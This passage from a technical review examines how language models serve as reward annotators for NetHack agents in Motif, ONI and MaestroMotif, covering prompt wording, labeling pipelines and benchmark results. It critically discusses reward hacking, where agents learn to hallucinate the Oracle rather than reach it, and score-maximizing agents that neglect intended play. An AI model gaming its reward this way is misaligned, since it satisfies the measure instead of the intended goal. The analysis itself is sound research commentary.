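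The language model's labels distinguished the goals, but it had more help than Motif's annotator did. Zheng and colleagues put four labeled examples in each prompt and changed the labels to suit the goal. In the combat prompt, "You kill the goblin! Welcome to experience level 4" is labeled helpful and "5 gold pieces." unhelpful, and the gold prompt reverses these labels. The model could therefore have labeled many common messages correctly by following the examples and ignoring the description of the goal. A prompt without examples would better test whether it understood the prohibition.

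The comparison also provides little evidence about similarity rewards in general. The original ELLM used a language model to represent whole pieces of text, which may capture some of the difference between "collect" and "never collect". Zheng and colleagues tried a sentence encoder, a network that does something similar, but it slowed training from about 28,000 steps per second to 1,400.

Prompting an agent toward a goal didn't necessarily make it good at that goal. The paper gives the results only as curves, so the range of each axis is a rough guide to how much gold the agents collected. The gold axis is numbered up to 8 for the agents trained on the language model's labels, 15 for the word-similarity agents, and 40 for the default goal, which encourages descending. The agent that the language model steered toward gold therefore seems to have collected less of it than agents whose reward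 barely distinguished gold from combat, and less than agents given the default goal. Ruling out the stairs may have kept the gold-seeking agent away from most of the gold.

### Two prompts with nearly the same meaning

The changes so far were deliberate. Klissarov and colleagues also wanted to know what happens when someone rewrites the prompt without meaning to change its content, so they wrote a reworded version and kept the same hint about good play. These are the main differences:

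| Part of the prompt | Default | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the two texts | "Descriptions" | "Messages" |
| Analysis | Describe what each text means | Describe the meaning and "obvious effect" of each text, using factual information |
| Blank texts | A note that a text may be empty | No note |
| Uncertainty | Not mentioned | An instruction to comment on it |
| Position of the hint | Before the instructions to analyze and compare | After them |
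| Basis for the choice | Which text is more likely to "make some progress" toward the goal | Which text is more likely to "show improvement" with respect to the goal |
| Answering "None" | An option | An option "under high uncertainty" |

On the score task, agents performed about equally well under the two prompts. There was no significant difference, either with the intrinsic reward alone or with both rewards.

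On the oracle task, where agents trained on both rewards, the default prompt led them to stay near the start and learn to hallucinate the Oracle. With the reworded prompt, they learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real one.

The researchers describe the prompts as very similar in meaning, and list the main changes as the questions about uncertainty, the mention of improvement and the word "message". They don't mention that they also moved the hint and dropped the note about blank texts. Either change could affect a language model's answers, though both look unimportant to a human reader. The blank message is the most common one in the game, so even a small change in how the annotator treats it would affect many pairs.

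The new condition on "None" changes the prompt's meaning as well as its style. When two messages are clearly equally unhelpful, the default prompt allows "None", but the reworded prompt might lead the annotator to pick one because there is no uncertainty about the comparison. Each "None" pulls the rewards of two messages together, so if the annotator used it less often, the reward model might learn differences that don't matter. However, an instruction to comment on uncertainty might instead lead the annotator to answer "None" more often.

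### From wording to behavior

Klissarov and colleagues attribute the result to the wording's effect on the annotator's preferences, which determine the reward model and so affect what the agent learns. This must be broadly right, since the prompt can't affect the agent any other way. But for the reworded prompt, they report only the wording and the agent's behavior, not the preferences or the reward model.

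Klissarov and colleagues could easily have measured how the prompt changed Llama 2's answers, because they used both prompts on the same pairs of messages. A count would show how often the answer changed, how often it was "None", and which kinds of message were preferred more or less often. They released the answers to both prompts with their code, so other researchers can still do this.

The second link is how those answers changed the reward model. The paper lists the highest- and lowest-ranked messages for the default prompt and the messages that rose furthest for the three specialists, but it has no list for the reworded prompt. So we don't know whether the new reward favored stairs more, fights less, or eating corpses less. Any of these might have steered agents away from the yellow mold.

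The wording may not have caused the difference. Training involves a lot of chance, so an exploit that takes several unlikely steps might appear in some runs and not in others, regardless of the prompt. The researchers don't state how many runs this comparison used.

Two further experiments would help show whether the new wording itself led agents to descend. Researchers could train several reward models on the same answers to the default prompt, changing only the random seed, and then train agents with each one. They could also give Llama 2 the default prompt again and train a new reward model and new agents from its answers, which would differ slightly because its replies are a little random. If agents sometimes learned to descend in these experiments too, the reworded prompt would be just one of many small changes that can alter the outcome.

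D'Oro writes that the exploit appears only with some wordings, which is a broad claim to base on two prompts. D'Oro also suggests that engineers may find it hard to predict whether a system like this will behave as intended. That concern would hold even if chance, rather than the wording, decided between the two solutions, because the outcome would be at least as hard to predict.

### Why a narrow goal can magnify small differences

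The researchers attribute the contrast between the tasks to the oracle task's much narrower definition of success. An agent can raise its score in many ways, such as fighting, descending or picking up gold. If a new prompt slightly reduces the reward for fighting, the agent may fight a little less, explore a little more and end up with about the same score. The oracle task rewards the agent only for standing next to something that looks like the Oracle.

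A made-up example shows how this can turn a small difference into a large one. Suppose that early in training, agents with one prompt hallucinate the Oracle in 3 games out of 100,000 and reach the real one in 1. With another prompt, they hallucinate it in 1 and reach the real one in 3. On the score task, these four games would hardly affect the average. On the oracle task, they are the only games that earn the large extrinsic reward. PPO makes the actions in those games more likely, so the more common solution is reinforced more often and may soon replace the other. Once an agent can reliably hallucinate the Oracle, it gains little by making the dangerous journey to the real one, which earns the same extrinsic reward.

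Results on the repaired oracle task fit this account. Agents trained on the default prompt's reward still made some progress on it, so that reward didn't prevent them from looking for the real Oracle. On the original task, they probably found the exploit first and had no reason to keep looking.

The explanation is plausible, but the agents may also have behaved differently on the score task in ways that their scores didn't reflect. Fighting and descending both earn points, so an agent could do less of one and more of the other without much change in its score. Klissarov and colleagues compared the two prompts on this task only by score and did not report kills, depth or survival time for the reworded one.

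## ONI: learning the reward while the agent plays

Motif's dataset came from agents trained on the game score. Zheng and colleagues object that this is partly circular, because an intrinsic reward is most needed where agents have no reward like the score to learn from. They add that the process is slow, because annotation can take days of GPU time and must finish before the agent starts training.

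Researchers could avoid using the score by collecting messages with a novelty-seeking agent, as *What Is Worth Representing?* did in other environments. This would probably work less well in NetHack, where agents trained only on RND's bonus made no significant progress through the dungeon, so their messages would cover little of the game.

Zheng and colleagues released ONI in October 2024 and published it in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2025. ONI uses a language model to label the agent's own messages online, during training, rather than offline as Motif does. It starts without any data. The agent acts almost at random at first, so the language model mostly labels messages about walls and closed doors, and occasionally one about a dead newt. These labels produce a reward that encourages the agent to kill more newts and open more doors. As the agent plays better, it sees new messages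 for the language model to label.

### Playing and labeling at the same time

The main engineering problem is that NetHack runs far faster than a language model. ONI uses the same training software as Motif, which plays 480 games at once and collects about 32,000 steps per second on one graphics card and 48 processor cores. The annotator, Llama 3.1 8B, runs on a separate machine. It labels about 810,000 messages during a run of 2 billion steps, which takes 19 to 20 hours. That is 11 or 12 labels per second, or one for every 2,500 steps:

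810,000 / 2,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0004 = 0.04%

If the game had to wait for a new label at every step, the run would take more than five years. ONI therefore lets the agent keep playing while the language model works. In the two versions that label single messages, the process is as follows:

1. The agent plays, and the system looks up each message in a table of labels.
2. If the message has no label, the system adds it to a queue.
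3. The language model takes messages from the queue and sends back their labels, which go into the table.
4. The training program updates the policy and, if there is one, the reward model.

This slows play only a little. The system runs at about 30,000 steps per second when it only looks up labels, and 26,000 when it also trains a reward model on them.

The queue is last in, first out, so the language model labels the newest message first. This keeps the labels close to what the agent is doing, but an older message may wait a long time. Zheng and colleagues chose this order for simplicity. They suggest a better system might prioritize messages whose reward is most uncertain.

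The labels are less scarce than the figure of 0.04% makes them seem, because most screens have no message and many of the others repeat an earlier one. ONI reuses its labels, so a single label for "You kill the newt!" applies to every newt the agent kills afterward.

Early in training, the reward model has few labels and could overfit by memorizing them instead of learning patterns that apply to other messages. The system therefore runs only a few updates each time new labels arrive until it has 25,000 labels, which takes a little over half an hour at the average labeling speed. After that, it updates the reward model continuously.

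ONI removes the wait before training, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the total GPU time spent on annotation. Motif's comparisons can be reused for any number of agents, while each ONI run has its own language model. Training five agents on each of four tasks takes 20 runs, or about 400 GPU hours of annotation for one version of ONI. Motif's whole dataset took an estimated 360 GPU hours, with a model almost nine times as large. ONI helps most when researchers want to train a few agents in an environment for which they have no data.

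### Three ways to define the reward

Zheng and colleagues built three versions of ONI, which differ in what they ask the language model and how they use its answers. All three divide the reward by the cube of the episodic count, as Motif does. The formulas below give the reward before this division.

**ONI-retrieval** has the language model label each message as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0), and stores the label:

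*r*(*m*) = the stored label of *m*, or 0 if *m* has no label yet

This version has no reward model, so it can't generalize. If the table contains "You kill the newt!" but not "You kill the gecko!", killing a gecko earns nothing until the language model has labeled that exact text. Gold is a particular problem because the message includes the amount, so the table needs a separate entry for each amount.

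**ONI-classification** uses the same labels to train a small network, which estimates the probability that a message is helpful:

*r*(*m*) = 1 if P(helpful | *m*) > η, and 0 otherwise

The threshold η is 0.5 in the main experiments. Like Motif's reward model, the network can generalize from newts to geckos. But its reward still doesn't reflect how good an event is, so a few gold pieces earn the same reward of 1 as a few hundred.

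**ONI-ranking** follows Motif. The language model compares two messages, and a reward model learns from its preferences using the Bradley-Terry formula. If *s*(*m*) is the score that the reward model gives a message, then

*r*(*m*) = (*s*(*m*) − μ) / σ if this is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise

Motif calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ once, from its fixed dataset. ONI has no fixed dataset, so it keeps a running estimate of both from the agent's experience. The threshold is 0 in the 2025 version, so only messages that score above the running mean earn a reward. ONI-ranking can express degrees of reward, but it gets fewer labels because the language model has to analyze two messages for each label.

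A made-up example shows the differences. Suppose the language model has judged the newt message and both gold messages to be good, but hasn't yet seen the gecko message:

| Message | ONI-retrieval | ONI-classification | ONI-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You kill the newt!" | 1 | 1 | Positive |
| "You kill the gecko!" | 0 | Probably 1 | Probably close to the newt's |
| "$ - 3 gold pieces." | 1 | 1 | Positive |
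| "$ - 300 gold pieces." | 1 | 1 | Can be higher than for 3 pieces |

ONI-ranking also uses Motif's default prompt, while the other two versions use an adapted one. The adapted prompt keeps the hint about monsters, gold and stairs and adds the four examples from the test of opposite goals, but with both the kill and the gold labeled helpful. Under this prompt, only "extremely helpful" messages count as helpful, and lukewarm and neutral ones count as unhelpful.

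### Results on the standard tasks

Zheng and colleagues trained five agents with each method on the score task, the staircase tasks for levels 3 and 4, and the oracle task. They reran Motif for comparison. Their version of the game had extra commands for eating, drinking potions, improving skills and casting spells, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the Motif paper.

ONI-classification matched Motif on the score task and both staircase tasks. It did worse than Motif on the oracle task but still did well. ONI-retrieval often did nearly as well as ONI-classification, which had a modest but consistent advantage. ONI-ranking did not do significantly better than ONI-classification. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward alone did reasonably well on the score task but failed completely on the other three.

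With five agents per method, a moderate difference from Motif could easily go unnoticed. Still, the staircase results support the objection to Motif's dataset, because ONI's agents started with no data.

The researchers also trained agents without any extrinsic reward and measured their experience level, dungeon level, gold and the number of different locations they explored. ONI-classification beat Motif on three of the four measures. The published version doesn't specify which three, but in the earlier version by Zheng and colleagues, ONI-classification did best on every measure except experience level, where ONI-ranking did best.

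These runs didn't use the game score at any stage, except that the prompt included an instruction to prefer agents that maximize it. Zheng and colleagues don't report the agents' scores, so we don't know whether these agents would also outscore agents trained on the score itself.

### Why ranking brought no clear gain

A reward that can take intermediate values should, in principle, be more useful than one that can only be 0 or 1. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, argues for Motif's approach on these grounds. A language model's direct judgment may reliably detect success, it argues, but is often too coarse to rank a situation among the alternatives, and comparisons give a finer reward.

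Zheng and colleagues suggest that the finer reward didn't help because their tasks cover only the very beginning of NetHack, where the same few good messages recur, such as ones about hidden passages and dead monsters. An agent may need to know only that these events are good, not which is best. The results without extrinsic reward fit this explanation, since the plot's dungeon-level axis is numbered only up to 3. The researchers expect ranking to help more when messages are more varied, but they didn't test this.

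The two versions also differed in more than the form of the reward. ONI-classification had four examples in its prompt and ONI-ranking had none. ONI-ranking's reward model received the rest of the game state as well as the message, which gave it more to learn from but also more irrelevant detail. It learned at a tenth of the rate and, judging by the plots, from about half as many labels. Any of these differences could have hidden a benefit from ranking. A fairer test would give both versions the same examples and inputs.

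Zheng and colleagues also removed the threshold from ONI-classification and used the estimated probability itself, which can take any value from 0 to 1, as the reward. Performance stayed about the same, as it did with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.7. They suggest this is because the probabilities moved close to 0 or 1 during training. The experiment isn't a good test of graded rewards. ONI labels each message only once, so the network never learns that a message is borderline. The probability also measures the network's confidence that a message is helpful, not how helpful it is, so three gold pieces and 300 could both get 0.99.

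### Training with fewer labels

When Zheng and colleagues ran the language model on four graphics cards instead of one, it produced roughly twice as many labels, but agent performance on the score and oracle tasks didn't change significantly. They conclude that many of the labels are probably redundant.

They then kept only a random 10% or 1% of the labels on the oracle task. The language model could produce at most 810,000 labels per run, so 1% was at most about 8,000. With 1%, ONI-retrieval's performance dropped sharply, while ONI-classification did about as well as before. This result is the clearest evidence that a reward model is worth training. A table with 99% of its entries missing gives no reward for most good events, but a network can learn from a few examples that messages beginning with "You kill the" are good.

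Motif collapsed when Klissarov and colleagues cut its dataset to a few tens of thousands of pairs. The cause could have been the small number of pairs or their lack of variety. ONI-classification's success with far fewer labels chosen at random makes lack of variety a more likely cause. But this evidence is indirect, because the two experiments used different tasks and kinds of label, and agents can succeed on the oracle task by hallucinating.

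### Why removing duplicates broke ranking

Zheng and colleagues tried two ways of choosing pairs for ONI-ranking. Both drew random pairs from a list of messages the agent had encountered, but one list included repeats and the other included each distinct message only once. Agents trained using the list without repeats failed to learn, even though removing repeats kept the language model from repeatedly comparing the same common messages.

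The researchers' explanation is that the reward model saw too little of the messages that matter most often. The list without duplicates leveled off at about 70,000 messages, and each was equally likely to be chosen. In a run with 400,000 comparisons, each message would appear in about

400,000 × 2 / 70,000 ≈ 11

of them. The blank message, which the agent sees on most screens, would get no more attention than a message it sees once in a million steps.

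The running mean may explain why a poor estimate for the blank message can stop an agent from learning, even though the episodic count already limits how much reward that message can bring. ONI-ranking subtracts the mean score over the agent's experience and gives no reward for messages that score below it. If blank screens count toward this mean, they largely determine it. A reward model that overrates the blank message would then raise the mean and could leave many useful messages with no reward.

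This would also explain why ONI-classification works even though it labels each message only once. It compares each message with a fixed threshold, so mislabeling the blank message doesn't change the reward for killing a newt.

The list may be short partly because of the failure, since agents that play badly see less of the game and so fewer different messages. In a standard run, ONI labels 810,000 messages, far more than the 70,000 on the list, without knowingly labeling any of them twice.

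### A baseline that only compares words

In the published paper, Zheng and colleagues also ran their word-matching version of ELLM on the standard tasks. It compares messages with a goal, which here is the hint from Motif's default prompt.

This baseline uses no language model to judge the messages, but it closely tracked or matched Motif and ONI when it included the episodic count. Without the count, it failed completely.

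The result weakens the case that Motif's gains came from a language model's understanding of NetHack. Word vectors contain no plan for playing the game, but they can match identical or related words, such as "kill" and "killing", and that was almost enough on these tasks. A person had already put much of the useful knowledge into the hint.

A language model seems most useful, compared with word similarity, when the designer can't describe good play in a few words or when the goal includes something to avoid. Motif did well on the score task even without the hint, whereas the word-similarity baseline needs a written goal. The baseline also failed to distinguish gold from combat in the test of opposite goals, while ONI succeeded.

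Zheng and colleagues also doubt that reward functions, which some researchers have language models write as code, can easily handle ordinary language in that form. But their own baseline needs only a few lines of code and a set of ready-made word vectors, and a language model might be able to write a similar program, or a list of good phrases, in a single reply. Zheng and colleagues didn't test a code-written reward.

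### How much the count can do alone

If such a crude choice of messages can work, the episodic count may explain more of the agent's success. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) tested how well counts work without a language model. Henaff later worked on both Motif and ONI. The study compared two bonuses on MiniHack, a collection of small tasks built from NetHack. The episodic bonus is 1 the first time something appears in a game and 0 after that. The global bonus is 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of times it has appeared across all of training.

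In one experiment, the bonuses counted messages. Agents without a bonus earned almost nothing on either of these tasks, which had a new map in every game:

| Task | Episodic message bonus | Global message bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Find a key and open a locked room | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Cross six rooms with lava walls | 0.59 | 0.99 |

A reward for new messages can solve a small task even if it ignores their meaning, because when few messages are possible, a new one, such as a report of a key on the floor, is often a sign of progress. In the full game, an agent can keep finding new messages without making progress, by bumping into things, getting hungry or annoying its pet.

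The global bonus did better on both tasks, which raises the question of whether it would also help Motif and ONI, since both count messages only within a game. When the bonuses counted the agent's map position in the lava rooms instead, the global bonus earned 0.99 with one fixed map but 0 with a new map in every game, where the episodic bonus earned 0.87. Henaff and colleagues conclude that global bonuses work well when games have a lot in common and episodic ones when they don't. They also found that multiplying the two bonuses gave more robust results across both kinds of setting. Unlike a map position, a message means much the same thing in every game, but neither the Motif paper nor the ONI paper tested adding a global count to the language model's reward.

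The most useful missing comparison is a simpler one, a constant reward of 1 for every message, which Zheng and colleagues didn't run in their own experiments. Klissarov and colleagues had found that this reward wasn't competitive with Motif, yet the word-similarity reward may not be very different from it. Sums of word vectors for ordinary English text often point in broadly similar directions, so most messages probably earn some reward, and the best ones only somewhat more. It would be surprising if such a small difference separated a weak baseline from one that nearly matches Motif. The extra commands or other changes in the set-up might have helped instead. Running the constant reward in the same set-up would have shown how much even a crude preference between messages adds to the count.

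## MaestroMotif: separate rewards for separate skills

Motif and ONI train each agent on one reward for the whole game. This works for a goal such as collecting gold, where the same events are good throughout, but other goals require different behavior at different stages. In the Discovery Hunger task, the agent must find the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon, eat there after getting hungry, and only then travel to Delphi, the Oracle's level. The staircase into the Mines is on one of levels 2 to 4, and Delphi is in the main branch between levels 5 and 9, so the agent has to go down, come back up and go down again.

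Motif's reward can't express this order. Climbing a staircase is a mistake on the way to the Mines but necessary on the way out, and the reward model gives the resulting message the same value in both cases. Even if the reward depended on the stages already completed, a single policy would still have to discover the whole sequence by trial and error.

Klissarov and colleagues introduced MaestroMotif in December 2024 to solve this problem, and presented it at ICLR 2025. The team included Motif's two lead researchers. MaestroMotif trains five skills, each with its own Motif reward. Each skill consists of a policy and rules for when it may start and when it stops. A short program selects which skill to use, and a language model can write a new program for each task without training the skills further.

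### Five skills described in English

The researchers chose the skills themselves and described each one in a sentence or two:

| Skill | Purpose | Words from its prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverer | Explore the current level, fight and collect items | "adventurous but only within the same dungeon level" |
| Descender | Find a staircase and go down | "strongly avoid staying on the same level" |
| Ascender | Find a staircase and go up | "no matter the consequences" |
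| Merchant | Sell items to shopkeepers | "Be careful not to steal from stores." |
| Worshipper | Use altars to learn whether items are cursed | "rather than for praying to or pleasing their god" |

For each skill, Llama 3.1 70B is prompted with the skill's description and compares pairs of observations. A separate reward model then learns from these comparisons, using Motif's preference loss. The reward models for the Descender and the Ascender can therefore score the same event in opposite ways.

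All five prompts also tell the annotator to "categorically refuse to anger or displease your god", and give making the god thunder as an example of what to avoid. Klissarov and colleagues don't explain this rule, but the agents could pray, and a NetHack hero who prays too often angers the god and may die as a result. Like the prohibitions in Motif's prompts, the rule can only take away a reward, not add a penalty.

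### More context for the annotator

In early experiments with MaestroMotif, messages alone didn't provide enough context for such specific preferences. MaestroMotif therefore also gives the annotator the hero's dungeon level and experience level. The annotator can then tell which way the hero is traveling even when the message is about something else.

MaestroMotif also showed the annotator how the game had changed over 100 steps, which gave it some history without a long text. The paper's example is hunger. A hero who is hungry now may have been full earlier, or may have been fainting and then eaten. Only the second hero has done something useful. Hunger isn't one of the two statistics the paper lists, but the same reasoning applies to the dungeon level, since a hero on level 3 may have just come down from level 2 or climbed up from level 4.

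Some of the observations came from games played by a Motif agent, and others came from Dungeons and Data, a public dataset that includes recordings of people playing NetHack. The human games covered a wider range of situations, presumably including far more visits to shops and altars than a Motif agent would make.

Klissarov and colleagues tested these changes by removing them. Without the hero's statistics, performance dropped to about 30% of the full system's. It dropped by a similar amount when the annotator saw the statistics but not how they had changed. Leaving out the human games also reduced performance. The original Motif reward therefore lacked information that mattered a great deal, at least for skills this specific.

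MaestroMotif rewards only the top 15% of observations for most skills and the top 5% for the Discoverer, whereas Motif rewards the top half. MaestroMotif also counts repeats over the last 20 steps instead of the whole game, because counting over a whole game can be difficult in other environments.

With the shorter count, the Descender can earn the full reward for every descent, because two descents are usually more than 20 steps apart. But the shorter count is also much easier to exploit. An agent that can produce the same rewarded observation every 25 steps earns 40 times the first reward over 1,000 steps, compared with at most 1.2 times under Motif's count. A Descender could in principle go up and down the same staircase all game. The rules for stopping a skill probably prevent this, because they can end the skill as soon as the hero reaches a new level.

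### Code for starting, stopping and choosing skills

A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, writes the rest of the system as Python code:

1. **Starting rules.** The Merchant and the Worshipper may start only when the right character or object is nearby. The code checks the symbols and colors around the hero, and can also check how many items the hero has. The other three skills need no such rule.
2. **Stopping rules.** The code receives the name of the skill, how long it has run, and the current and previous dungeon levels. The prompt also requires it to stop any skill when the Merchant or Worshipper can start.
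3. **A training program.** This program explores each of the first few levels fully, going down to a maximum depth and then back up to level 1. It switches to the Merchant or the Worshipper whenever it can.

The training program also keeps the Ascender from climbing the stairs on level 1, which would take the hero out of the dungeon and end the game. The Ascender's reward might encourage this, because its prompt states a strong dislike of staying on a level, with no exception for level 1. In the published code, the program calls the Ascender only when the hero is below level 1.

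A second neural network could learn to choose between skills instead of code, but *Discovering Temporal Structure*, which shares several authors with MaestroMotif, suggests that code may be simpler and take less computing. Writing and revising a program to choose skills took about 9,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on average, which costs around three cents at the price the researchers quote.

### Training the skills together

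All five skills share one neural network, the standard CDGPT5 agent with an extra input that identifies the active skill. When the training program selects a skill, the network plays until the stopping rule applies, and PPO trains it on that skill's reward, with no extrinsic reward.

A game during training usually involves several skills. When Klissarov and colleagues instead trained each skill in separate games, most skills failed to learn to earn their own rewards. The Merchant, for example, can earn a reward only after the hero finds a shop, and shops are rarely near the start. If it trains alone, it has to learn to survive, explore and use stairs before it can make its first sale. When the skills train together, the Discoverer and Descender get the hero to a shop, where the Merchant takes over.

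With this arrangement, the agent also learns the skills in a sensible order that nobody planned, which the researchers call an emergent curriculum. At first the hero dies before reaching many shops or altars, so the basic skills get nearly all the practice. As they improve, the hero travels further and the Merchant and Worshipper skills get more practice. The learning curves show the basic skills improving first.

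The shared network was also important. Performance collapsed when each skill had its own output layer, a common design for such systems. MaestroMotif suggests that the skills interfered with each other because some were active far more often than others. The Discoverer, for instance, ran almost 50 times as often as the Worshipper.

### Discovery Hunger in code

The user describes a new task in English, and Llama 3.1 405B writes a program that chooses between the trained skills to attempt it. The model also writes a small simulation to test the program and uses the result to revise the code up to three times. These revisions helped the 405-billion-parameter model but made no significant difference for smaller ones.

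The published program for Discovery Hunger works like this:

1. It looks for the Mines by exploring and going down. On the level with two staircases down, it calls the Descender. If the hero ends up in the main branch instead of the Mines, it calls the Ascender and tries again.
2. When the hero reaches the Mines, it records them as explored and calls the Discoverer.
3. At the next decision, it records the food as eaten and calls the Discoverer again.
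4. It then calls the Ascender to leave the Mines.
5. Back in the main branch, it calls the Descender until the hero reaches level 9.

The last step does not require recognizing Delphi. Delphi is always between levels 5 and 9, so a hero who goes down the main branch to level 9 must pass through it.

The third step is a mistake. The program records the food as eaten when it calls the Discoverer, before the hero can eat anything, and never checks whether the hero is hungry. The prompt instructed the model to update such records in the simulation, as if the game were changing them, and not in the program itself. Klissarov and colleagues write that the model afterwards adds code to read these values from the game, which might correct the error. As published, though, the program leaves the Mines after two turns of the Discoverer, whether or not the hero has eaten, so success depends on the hero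 happening to get hungry and eat during that time.

The simulation is unlikely to catch this kind of error because the same model writes both the program and its test. If both are based on the assumption that exploring the Mines leads to a meal, the simulated hero will get one. The researchers acknowledge that the test isn't foolproof and suggest showing the model records of real play so that it can improve its code.

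The task description also gave help beyond the one-sentence goal. It explained how the two branches connect, stated that the Discoverer would find food in the Mines, and pointed to two existing functions for traveling between the branches. The program takes the number of the level where the Mines begin as an input, and this number varies from game to game. A player would have to explore to find that level, and the researchers don't explain how the program gets the number.

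Even so, the agent completed the whole sequence in 7.9% of games. On separate tasks, it reached the Mines in 46% of games and Delphi in 29%. If these were independent, it would reach both in about 13% of games, so 7.9% is a respectable result for a task that also requires eating and making a return journey.

### Results against agents trained for each task

Klissarov and colleagues built a benchmark of nine tasks from the early part of NetHack. Navigation tasks require reaching a place, including Minetown, a settlement deeper in the Mines. Interaction tasks count sales and other dealings with shopkeepers, items whose price the agent learns from a shopkeeper, and items that it checks for curses at an altar. Besides Discovery Hunger, there are two composite tasks:

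- Golden Exit requires moving between the first three levels until the hero has 20 gold pieces and 25 kills, then trying to quit the game.
- Level Up & Sell requires staying on level 1 until experience level 4, then selling an item to a shopkeeper and surviving another 300 steps.

MaestroMotif used the same skills for every task. The other methods in the table trained a new agent for each task, at several GPU-days per agent. "Text similarity" rewards an agent when its observations are close to the task description, as measured by a text encoder. The last column shows agents trained on the task's own reward plus the game score.

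| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif | Text similarity | Task reward and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3% | 3.2% |
| Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transactions | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Prices identified | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Items checked for curses | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Golden Exit | 24.8% | 0% | 0% | not reported |
| Level Up & Sell | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | not reported |
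| Discovery Hunger | 7.9% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

MaestroMotif's figures are averages over the nine combinations of three rounds of skill training and three rounds of code writing. The gaps are too large to be due to chance. A language model that chose the game's actions directly did even worse than Motif, succeeding 0.1% of the time on the Mines and never on anything else.

The benchmark favors MaestroMotif because the same researchers chose both the skills and the tasks. The Merchant skill deals with shopkeepers and the Worshipper skill checks items at altars, so the interaction tasks measure almost exactly what these two skills were trained to do. The composite tasks are a better test of combining skills, since no single skill matches any of them.

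MaestroMotif also had more information about the game than Motif, including skill descriptions, strategies and facts about the dungeon. To test whether this explained the difference, the researchers added all of it to the prompt for Motif's annotator. This didn't help. Motif's success rate stayed at 9% for the Mines and fell from 2% to 1.7% for Delphi, and its interaction results barely changed.

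This result is expected from how Motif works. A strategy such as "leave the Mines after eating" is useful only to a system that can track whether the hero has eaten. MaestroMotif's program can do this with a single variable. Motif's reward model only scores what it is shown, so a better-informed annotator can't make the reward change from one stage to the next. The experiment therefore supports using separate skills, but it doesn't show that the extra information was unimportant to MaestroMotif.

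The MaestroMotif paper doesn't specify whether the Motif agents in this comparison also had the improved annotation, with statistics and human games. If they didn't, some of the gap may come from the annotation instead of the skills, though probably not all of it. MaestroMotif without the statistics kept about 30% of its performance, and 30% of its success rate on the Mines would be 14%, still above Motif's 9%.

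### High scores without these behaviors

Klissarov and colleagues also ran the navigation and interaction tasks with agents trained to get a high game score, including some that had learned by imitating an expert player. Despite their scores, these agents rarely reached the places or used the shops and altars in the benchmark. The researchers conclude that maximizing the score doesn't match what NetHack players value.

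The comparison shows that a high score is weak evidence that an agent can do the things most players learn early on. It is a little unfair to the agents MaestroMotif was compared with, because they weren't asked to visit shops. It also doesn't show that MaestroMotif was closer to winning. A player must pass through Delphi to win, but can skip the Mines.

Other evidence supports this. Killing weak monsters on the first levels is a fairly safe way to earn points. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) describes an agent told to stay on the first two levels, where new monsters keep appearing and the hero can gain experience. The agent often starved because it didn't find enough corpses to eat. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, which ranked entrants by their median score, Hambro and colleagues found that some teams deliberately kept their agents near the top of the dungeon. This protected weak heroes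 but probably contributed to the large number of deaths from starvation.

A game that ends in an early death can score more than twice as much as a win. According to Hambro and colleagues, a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, though the average winning game scores 6.98 million. The best bot in the competition scored over 30,000 in 5% of its games as a valkyrie, but it never came close to winning. Hambro and colleagues still considered score a reasonable guide to good play in general, and an average win does score far more than any bot did.

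Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, a benchmark that tests language models on games, replaced the score with an estimate based on games played by people. They calculated how often players went on to win after reaching each dungeon level and each experience level. An agent's progress is the larger of the two:

progress = max(*p*(deepest dungeon level), *p*(highest experience level))

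An agent that never leaves dungeon level 1 or gains experience gets 0%, and a win counts as 100%. This measure ignores gold and rewards killing another newt only if it leads to a new experience level. However, it can overstate an agent's progress. People who reach dungeon level 10 usually have the strength and equipment to survive there, but an agent that rushes down and is about to die gets the same credit.

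The choice of measure can change which agent looks better. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, a small language model that was trained on the score and chose individual actions averaged 335 points. The same model without training, but with a library of ready-made skills, averaged 216. Yet the trained model hardly left the first dungeon level. Its deepest level averaged 1.5, compared with 2.5 for the untrained one. Like the score, the progress measure favored the trained model (1.9% against 1.5%) despite this difference in depth, presumably because the trained model gained more experience.

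### Behaviors that the skills can't compose

MaestroMotif is limited to what its five skills can do in combination. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge this limit and advise designers to choose skills with the eventual tasks in mind. None of the five skills is for eating, so the Discovery Hunger program has to call the Discoverer, even though the hero may not eat. A better program could keep calling the Discoverer until the hero had eaten, but making the hero look for food would require a new skill, with its own prompt, annotations and training.

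*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* measured the effect of missing skills. Programmers wrote its 78 skills as code, and a language model chooses among them during play, which is the reverse of MaestroMotif's division of labor. When the researchers removed the skills for exploring and using stairs, agents that could use only skills made much less progress. Agents that could also choose individual actions generally lost less progress when skills were removed. In one game, a vault guard demanded that the hero drop all their gold, which none of the skills could do. The language model dropped the gold with individual commands, walked out and went back to using skills.

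MaestroMotif's program has no such fallback, because it can only return the name of a skill. The skills are more flexible than fixed code, since each is a neural network that can use any of the agent's actions and could learn to handle a vault guard if that led to a reward. But the skills stop learning before anyone assigns the agent a task. If a task depends on a situation that rarely came up in training, a new program can call the skills in a different order but can't train them to handle it.

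## The language model as judge and as player

Motif, ONI and MaestroMotif all assume that a language model can judge events in a game it cannot play. That was a fair description of language models in 2023. By late 2026 the best ones could get much further into NetHack, so the case for using them as judges depends more on cost than it used to.

### The case for judging in 2023

Klissarov and colleagues argued that a language model's knowledge is at the wrong level of detail for playing. It may include the fact that keys open doors, but playing requires turning such facts into keyboard commands. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* gives the example of throwing a weapon, which requires a command, then a letter for the item, then a direction. Motif's annotator doesn't need this knowledge of the controls. It also needs only a short caption of what happened, whereas a model that plays needs a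 full text description of each situation.

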